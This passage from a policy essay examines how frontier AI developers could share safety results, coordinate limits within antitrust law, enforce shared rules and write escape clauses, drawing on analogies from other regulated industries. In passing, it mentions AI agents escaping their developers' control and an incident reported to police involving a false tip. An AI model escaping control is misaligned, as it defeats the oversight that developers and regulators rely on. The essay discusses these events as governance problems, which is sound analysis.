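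A candid incident report could help people who sue and, as Hoefer points out, a regulator or prosecutor. A developer can meet California's requirements without much candour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), its report has to give the nature and date of the incident and whether a frontier model was involved. An engineer at another developer could not fix much with those details.

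Attackers can also learn from detailed reports, which is one argument for anonymised summaries like OpenAI's. Test results raise a similar problem, since the exact steps a model used to design a weapon would help someone build one. A developer can usually report the result without the steps.

The developer that discloses first faces criticism and bad publicity that quieter rivals avoid. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic after it told them about the false tip in October 2026, whereas a developer that had found a similar tip in its logs and kept quiet would have faced no criticism. Anthropic also filed that month to sell shares to the public, which made bad publicity more damaging, although hiding a serious incident from investors would have carried legal risk.

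Withholding results hurts a developer more once most competitors publish theirs. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that after the report cards appeared in Pennsylvania, surgeons with poor ratings or no rating lost patients, while highly rated surgeons gained no clear advantage. If AI buyers behave the same way as these patients, publishing no result could hurt a developer about as much as publishing a bad one. This penalty doesn't exist while only one or two developers publish, so developers have a reason to start together.

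### Four ways to disclose

A developer can publish all its results immediately, publish them after a delay, share them only with other developers, or show them to an auditor who publishes a verdict.

| Choice | What rivals can check | What buyers can compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Almost everything | Almost everything | Exposes weaknesses and rewards flattering figures |
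| Delayed publication | Past conduct | Older models | Results may be out of date |
| Confidential sharing among peers | As much as members reveal | Nothing | No public pressure to keep the limit |
| An auditor's verdict | Whether a member passed | Whether a developer passed | Depends on the auditor's access and independence |

Full publication puts the most pressure on a developer to keep its limit, but also to choose measures that make it look good. It suits simple facts that can't help an attacker, such as who may use a restricted ability and how many versions of a model the developer tested.

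A delay gives victims time to make repairs, but a long one makes the report much less useful to buyers. The first fertility report covered treatment in 1995 and came out in December 1997, which was tolerable because clinics' methods changed gradually. At the rate AISI estimated in April, with capabilities doubling every four months, AI models would become 64 times as capable in two years. Buyers would learn almost nothing about the model on sale from a report that late. A fixed delay of a few weeks, or less if the repair is finished sooner, would keep most of the benefit.

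Professionals tend to prefer confidential sharing. In one questionnaire cited by *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90% of heart surgeons wanted someone to collect data on individual surgeons but not publish it. Surgeons have less reason to avoid very sick patients if only colleagues will see the results, and developers would likewise have less reason to avoid hard tests. But customers can't reward restraint they don't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether the members are enforcing the limit on one another.

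An auditor could examine sensitive evidence and tell the public only whether the developer had kept its limit. California's SB 1047 would have made audits mandatory, but the governor vetoed it. The signatories of the White House Accord have since promised to hire auditors themselves, so each company will choose and pay the people who judge it.

When inspectors visited selected fertility clinics and compared their reports with patients' records, they found errors in less than 5% of cases for most items. The figures were accurate but still misled patients, because the rules let clinics leave treatment cycles out. An auditor who only confirmed that an AI developer had copied its test scores correctly would miss the same problem. The auditor would also need a list of every test and every version of the model, and the authority to object to the measures themselves.

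Developers can use different methods for different information. Under a limit on hacking abilities, for example, they could all publish the same short table on the same day, showing how many practice networks each model broke into, how many dangerous requests its filters blocked and how many legitimate ones they refused. They could keep the details of a weakness among themselves until it was fixed, as a registry might. The auditor would check that nobody had left out a prototype or swapped hard tests for easy ones.

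## Choosing a lawful way for competitors to agree

Developers have to talk to one another before they can publish the same table on the same day. Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), they have plenty of room to agree on what the table contains, but much less to agree on when to sell a product. If three developers agreed to withhold a hacking model for six months, they could break the law even if all three believed the model was dangerous.

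### Why a joint delay can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to good motives or results. They judge most others by the rule of reason, asking whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps it.

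A joint delay hurts customers much as a joint price rise does, because they can't turn to a competitor for a better offer. Lawfare explains that a coordinated pause can therefore count as a limit on output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that it could also count as an agreement to slow innovation. If the agreement is illegal, the government can prosecute the companies, and customers can sue for three times what they lost. A court could make any one of the companies pay the full amount.

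Section 1 covers only agreements. A developer that sees a rival withhold a model and independently does the same has not agreed to anything, even if it expects the rival to keep holding back. Imitation is therefore lawful, but outsiders may struggle to tell it from agreement. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also called xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made commitments to one another, not just that they publicly supported the same idea.

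A developer's offer to pause if its rivals do the same carries a similar risk, because a prosecutor could read it as an invitation to collude. The developer could reduce this risk by responding only to what rivals have already done in public and never negotiating a pause with them.

### The engineers' code of ethics

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The US government sued in 1972. The society replied that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, hasty work that could endanger the public.

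In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether competitive bidding endangered public safety, as the society claimed. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that a defendant can't use it to argue that competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act. Competitors who think competition in their industry is too dangerous have to ask Congress for an exception.

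The usual argument for a joint AI slowdown closely resembles the engineers' argument. Its supporters believe that a race tempts every developer to cut corners, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A court could accept this reasoning and still find the agreement illegal.

The ruling leaves room for rules that promote competition. A common safety test might qualify, because it would let buyers compare models on safety as well as ability. An agreed release date is harder to defend on this ground, because its purpose is to temporarily stop developers from competing.

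Antitrust experts disagree about how far the ruling limits AI agreements. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert said the ruling arguably prevents agencies from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits, and that allowing this for safety would invite the same for many other social goals. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help.

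### The carmakers' pollution controls

In January 1969 the US government accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to slow the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies shared patents and pooled research, which they had presented as a public-spirited effort against smog. The government alleged that they had also agreed to install new devices only on dates they all accepted, so that none would have to compete with a rival's cleaner cars.

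The carmakers denied this and settled later that year without a trial. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted the technical information they could exchange. Because no court ruled on the evidence, the case is a weaker guide to the law than the engineers' case.

The carmakers allegedly held back a safety device. An agreement among AI developers to hold back a dangerous product could easily hold back safety improvements too. Suppose five developers agree that their filters must block 95% of dangerous requests, and that nobody will introduce a better filter until all five can match it. The second promise would deprive customers of a safer product, as the carmakers' alleged scheme did. A lawful agreement would set a minimum and leave every member free to exceed it at any time without consulting the others.

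In a similar later case, the European Commission fined the carmakers Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for colluding on technology to clean diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission found that the companies could have cleaned exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. This was its first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development.

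### The law in late 2026

American developers have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In a comment to that inquiry, the Mercatus Center proposed judging collaborations by whether they are likely to reduce consumer welfare, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Under this standard, a shared safety test could benefit consumers, while a joint delay would need much closer examination.

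The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is still useful. It says that competitors are unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates.

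Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable letter wouldn't stop customers from suing.

The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from this uncertainty is hidden, because it occurs when companies narrow, delay or abandon a collaboration. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely announce plans they have dropped. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a possible example: American developers are not working together to stop others from copying their models' abilities, although all of them would benefit. They may also have commercial reasons to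 keep their defences to themselves.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on "technical development". Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if they prove four things:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
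3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition from a substantial part of the market.

This test gives a safety argument more room than the 1978 American ruling does, but developers would find it hard to meet. They would have to show, for instance, that no developer could have protected the public equally well by delaying alone. The fourth condition would also be difficult to meet if all the leading developers joined. According to Fladgate, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in September that she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support pacing, but her invitation does not change Article 101.

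### Five routes to a shared limit

The table lists five routes from the lowest legal risk to the highest. The last column ranks them by how much they could achieve, where 1 is the most.

| Route | Legal risk | What it can achieve | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing one's own limit | Very low | Rivals may copy the limit | 4 |
| Obtaining a statutory exemption | Low in the US for whatever the statute covers, but it gives no protection in the EU | A common limit on pace or release, with penalties | 1 |
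| Sharing safety findings | Low for technical facts, higher for plans | Each developer can see the same danger | 5 |
| Writing open technical standards | Moderate | A common test and minimum safeguards | 3 |
| Agreeing through a government-convened process | High for pace or release, unless a statute protects it | A common limit that most large developers accept | 2 |

A developer that announces its own limit should explain its reasons to the public and customers. If it also says it expects rivals to match the limit by March, the announcement starts to look like a proposal to them.

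Developers can tell one another how an agent escaped without saying when they plan to release the repaired model. Restricting who can join the exchange may also create legal risk. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview and let them exchange technical information. ProMarket warns that such exchanges can lead members to act alike, and that courts might treat a closed group as an illegal joint refusal to deal with outsiders. Google, for example, could secure its products before rivals outside the group could. A shared registry would be legally safer if any developer could join on the same terms.

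Companies have sometimes abused standard-setting to block competitors. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic, so they recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They won narrowly, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. The steel makers had raised safety concerns about plastic, but the Court objected to how they had packed the meeting. An AI standards body could guard against this by admitting small developers, users and independent scientists, and by limiting how many votes any industry group holds.

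Making a standard compulsory also raises the legal risk. The European Commission's guidelines are most favourable to standards that anyone can help write and nobody has to follow. But a non-binding deployment limit will do little to hold back a developer that wants to release a model. Developers could reduce this problem by using the same test and letting each company decide how to act on the result.

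Government involvement may protect developers less than they expect. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, but using it to reduce production would be much more controversial.

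The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides a partial exemption. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and if companies register a venture, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example, this would reduce damages from $3 billion to $1 billion. Joint safety research could qualify, but a pacing agreement probably could not, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture.

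Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a new exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Even if enacted as described, the exemption would not let developers agree on a release date.

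### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. If he meant conversations about threats and escaped agents, a waiver was probably unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. But Amodei's plan also called for limits on the rate of progress, and the engineers' case supports his caution about those. An agency's waiver wouldn't fully solve the problem, because customers could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

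It is also unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei called his waiver narrow.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. He compared this work to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The comparison fits sharing incident reports, which helps airlines avoid one another's mistakes without limiting how many flights they sell, but it would not justify an agreement to ground a popular aircraft. According to Bloomberg, the three companies seemed to be discussing safety cooperation rather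 than an agreed slowdown, so Lehane may be right about those talks without contradicting Amodei about pace. OpenAI also had an interest in calling the talks lawful, since they had already begun.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He fears that the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had said competition between model developers looked healthy, citing their near-weekly releases. If competition is healthy, a broad exemption could do real damage. His objection is weaker against an exemption that only let any developer,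 including a new one, warn others about an escape.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Cohere competes with these companies, but that does not make him wrong. Companies outside an ordinary cartel usually benefit from it, because they can sell what its members hold back. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google delayed their best models by six months, Cohere could use the time to catch up. But Cohere would suffer if the group's rules bound outsiders, for instance if governments bought only models that passed a test the three had designed.

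Costly requirements could have the same effect. *The American Conservative* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A small developer could not afford that average of $200 million a year, though it might need less evaluation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a "ruse" but still proposes a way to structure safety talks, so even firm critics of a waiver may accept some cooperation.

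In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that AI developers would form a cartel like the oil producers', partly because Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one. If Meta stayed out, it could take customers from the cartel's members.

By November Amodei had turned to legislation. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace frontier development more generally. Developers obeying such a law would not need to agree with one another, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear, but the limits would no longer be voluntary.

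### What the forums have produced

Developers have discussed common rules in several forums, none of which has publicly committed them to the same release decision.

| Forum | Wording | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Members will share information about flaws, unauthorised access and dangerous capabilities | A private agreement to share, with each member setting its own limits |
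| White House Accord | Signatories will monitor their models and have outsiders check that the monitoring works | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, with no known penalty for missing them |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | It would set standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | None while it remains a plan |
| Dumfries House Principles | Developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Unclear |

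The Frontier Model Forum carries the least legal risk as long as its members share only technical information. Its reports on safeguards also let a developer adopt a rival's method without promising anything in return.

Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and Hiscott and Hendrycks (*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026) treat the White House Accord as voluntary. LaCasse (*UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*) calls the deadlines set in December binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

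The accord's four layers of control are fairly safe under antitrust law because each company applies them to itself. The signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards needs more care. If they used those meetings to compare release dates, the president's support would not protect them.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis. He wanted the United States to create an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight,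 but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Altman reportedly told staff that they would have to create the body without relying on the government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

A federal statute requires most brokers to belong to a body like FINRA, and a government commission approves FINRA's rules. This federal oversight gives brokers who follow the rules considerable protection from antitrust suits. Three AI companies that set up a similar body by themselves would not have that protection.

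Reports conflict on whether the authority has launched. The original September report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described only a plan to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Until the companies publish a charter and a list of members, the authority is best treated as a proposal.

It is also unclear whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, names no signatories. It says people from these companies contributed to the Principles or attended the launch, and it quotes an OpenAI executive welcoming the Principles. The foundation also says the Principles do not aim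 "to prescribe a regulatory system".

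## Enforcing a limit against members and dealing with outsiders

None of these forums has publicly punished a developer for breaking a common rule. Retaliation as in the repeated game would end the limit for everyone. To punish only the offender, the other members would need a way to catch it and a sanction that hurts it. Companies that never joined are a separate problem, because they have broken no promise.

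### How three industries enforced their rules

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other companies visit every plant | At first, companies assessed themselves | Mainly the companies' own checks |
| Sanction | A bad grade in front of other chief executives, and dearer insurance | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the early years | Loss of membership |
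| Outside pressure | A regulator that can shut a plant | Public anger after a disaster | Government guidance and cautious customers |

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American plant owners founded after Three Mile Island, inspects each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn at a private meeting which plants did best and worst. The insurer that the plant owners jointly own considers the grades when it sets premiums.

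According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies accepted this because they believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. It also helped that most of them sold electricity as local monopolies, so their engineers weren't inspecting competitors, as an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would be.

Peer pressure still sometimes failed. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its top executives left the following year. Rees argues that the institute's influence depended on the regulator, which could close a plant when the industry could not.

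The chemical industry had much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Their trade association made the codes a condition of membership, but companies reported on their own progress and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

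In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that facilities had to report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

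Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a statistical method meant to correct for this and still found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. But their companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

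The difference may exist because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers may follow a shared rule against agents escaping more faithfully than one on filtering dangerous requests, because an escape embarrasses them and a filtering failure may never come to light. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s.

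Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 the industry split over how to screen orders. A mostly German association wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders, while two large companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper automatic check that critics thought was too weak. That November the association published its code, and DNA2.0, Geneart and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also included human review. The two groups ended up with similar rules, although their rivalry could have pushed both toward the cheapest standard.

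The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of world capacity, which leaves a large gap for a determined buyer. Suppose members catch every dangerous order, non-members catch none, and a buyer picks suppliers at random in proportion to their size. The buyer has a 20% chance of succeeding with the first supplier and a 49% chance within three tries (1 − 0.8³).

Screening is also less reliable in practice. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A company could follow the common protocol and still miss a deliberately disguised order. An AI limit could fail in the same way if inspectors only confirmed that each developer had a filter, without trying to get past it.

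### What FINRA can do to a member

Stan reports that nobody has set out the enforcement powers of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The authority is modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, whose enforcement powers depend heavily on federal law.

| Power | FINRA | An AI body without government backing |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Can demand documents and testimony from firms and their staff, and punish those who refuse | Could demand only what members had agreed to provide |
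| Fine | Can fine firms and individuals | Could fine members if their contract allowed it |
| Bar individuals | Can bar someone from working for any member firm | Could not stop other developers from hiring them |
| Suspend or expel | Can put a firm out of most brokerage business | Could remove a developer's name from a list |

The main difference between self-regulation by brokers and by AI developers is the effect of expulsion. Most brokers must belong to a self-regulatory body, so an expelled firm can no longer serve the public. An expelled AI developer could keep selling the same model to the same customers. Members could agree not to deal with it or hire its staff, but that might be an illegal boycott.

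A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that even FINRA can't sue to collect its fines. Firms that want to stay in business pay anyway, because otherwise they would lose their membership. An AI industry body could avoid this problem by asking members for a deposit when they join.

The size of the deposit would depend on how often inspectors caught breaches. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a guaranteed loss of more than one point was enough to remove the temptation to release. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty must be more than four points. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, an adequate deposit might be more than it would agree to pay, so improving inspection would be more realistic.

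Government backing also protects members from the self-regulator. A broker can appeal a FINRA decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a court. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast procedure to expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the case. A small AI developer expelled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would want a similar right, because its competitors would have decided the case.

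### Escape clauses

Some developers say in their safety frameworks how they will respond to defection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment to pause with promises that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
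| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Neither of these | No promise to delay |

Anthropic therefore promises to wait if it is well ahead or if everyone else is careful, but makes no promise about a close race with one careless rival. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself judges whether a situation applies and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

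In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) made explicit that its policy also leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Its six-week delay in November was probably a discretionary pause of this kind, since its main rivals were only months behind or ahead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower clause, which lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press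 Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic defends its clause by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

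An escape clause can also make a developer more willing to adopt a limit. In the assurance game, a developer gets 3 points a round if both developers limit, 0 if only it limits, 2 if only it releases and 1 if both release. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the rival either limits in all of them, with probability p, or releases in all of them. A developer that always releases then expects 20p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 10p, points.

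A developer that limits unconditionally expects 30p, so it needs p to be at least 50%, as in a single round. If an escape clause lets it release from the second round onwards once it discovers that its rival has released, it loses only one round. It then expects 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p, which beats releasing when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The clause makes it sensible to try the limit with a rival it hardly trusts. Slow detection would reduce this benefit, since the developer would go longer without the ability before responding.

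The case against escape clauses is that one careless company can release all the others from their promises. Suppose six developers share a limit and each has a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it is 26% in the first year and 46% within two years. If each developer has an escape clause that any breach can trigger, the limit has the same chance of collapsing.

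OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the offender wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If careful developers' filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a newcomer's block 50%, the careful developers could drop to 51% and still be stricter than the newcomer. The condition on overall risk should rule out a drop that large, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met while under pressure to compete.

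A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had turned an unconditional policy into a conditional one and could have written the condition down from the start. This is slightly unfair, because a footnote in the 2024 version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the main text promised a pause, and a rival that relied on that promise would have been misled.

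Developers could write clauses that are harder to abuse. An outside evaluator, instead of the developer, could confirm that a competitor's model has the dangerous ability and lacks the safeguard. The developer could then relax only that safeguard, for a fixed period, and restore it if the competitor fixed the problem. With these restrictions, developers would keep most of their protection against being left behind, and a false alarm would do less harm.

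### How long closed developers can delay an ability

Outsiders matter most when they publish open weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt.

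In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If closed developers withhold an ability and open-weight developers do not, the public gets it when an open-weight model catches up or when the closed developers give in, whichever comes first. The next table illustrates this with numbers that are all invented except Epoch AI's four months.

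| Case | Months until an open-weight model has the ability | Months the closed developers keep the limit | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate holds | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Closed developers give in early | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Open-weight developers can't copy the withheld model | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| A thief publishes the closed model's weights | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Open-weight developers also wait six months | 10 | 12 | 10 |

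Keeping the limit for a year instead of six months makes no difference in the first case, because the open-weight model arrives after four months. The third case assumes that open-weight developers learn partly from closed models' answers, so withholding a model from the public might lengthen the lag by depriving them of those answers. Published research would shorten the lag, because these developers could use it to build the ability themselves.

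Epoch AI's figure is an average for general capability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. Large models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can run one even when the weights are free. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, so these abilities may spread even if the developer tried to block them.

A four-month lag can still be useful. If closed developers give a new hacking ability to defenders first, a software company that needs three months to fix its products will finish in time, but a hospital that needs six months to install the repairs will be exposed for two. If capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimated in April, the public will be one doubling behind the vetted users. The limit gives defenders a constant head start, but doesn't keep any particular ability from the public for long.

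### The facial recognition withdrawals of 2020

Outsiders can make a limit almost pointless if they are at least as advanced as the members. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June, Amazon banned police from using its software for a year. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a federal law. All three announcements came within three days, and the companies did not need an agreement to make them.

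Police forces could still buy the technology from specialist companies such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, some of which had more police customers than the companies that had withdrawn. The withdrawals therefore changed who supplied the police more than what the police could do. They may have added to the pressure for local bans, but five years later Congress had still not passed the law Microsoft wanted.

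Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. IBM's position was less clear. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract worth almost $70 million for a British government biometrics system that would include facial recognition. IBM said this was not the general-purpose software it had given up. Because IBM had defined its own limit, no one else could say with authority whether the company had broken it.

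Facial recognition for the police was a small business for all three companies, so restraint cost them little. Advanced AI models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies have more to lose by withholding an ability. But their restraint achieves more than IBM's did, because most outsiders are some months behind.

### The case for legal backing

A law can bind companies that would never join a voluntary limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to stop a release.

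Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees also described commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

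The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. A voluntary AI body would lack these powers. Ministers, whom voters can remove, would decide how much risk is acceptable, with AISI supplying the evidence. Companies that profit from a release currently make that decision.

Australia's plan, announced on 10 November, would cover every frontier company that wants to operate there, including foreign ones. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and keep up with new standards. Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to decide which companies count as frontier developers, how independent evaluators would get access, or whether directors could be personally liable. Until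 it decides, a developer can't tell whether the law would stop it from releasing a model.

One objection to mandatory testing is that it favours rich companies, as costly voluntary standards can. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes this point about OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, including rules on when development should slow or stop, but adds that this doesn't make OpenAI wrong. OpenAI proposes that the rules concentrate on the largest developers, which would spare small companies but could miss one that published dangerous open weights.

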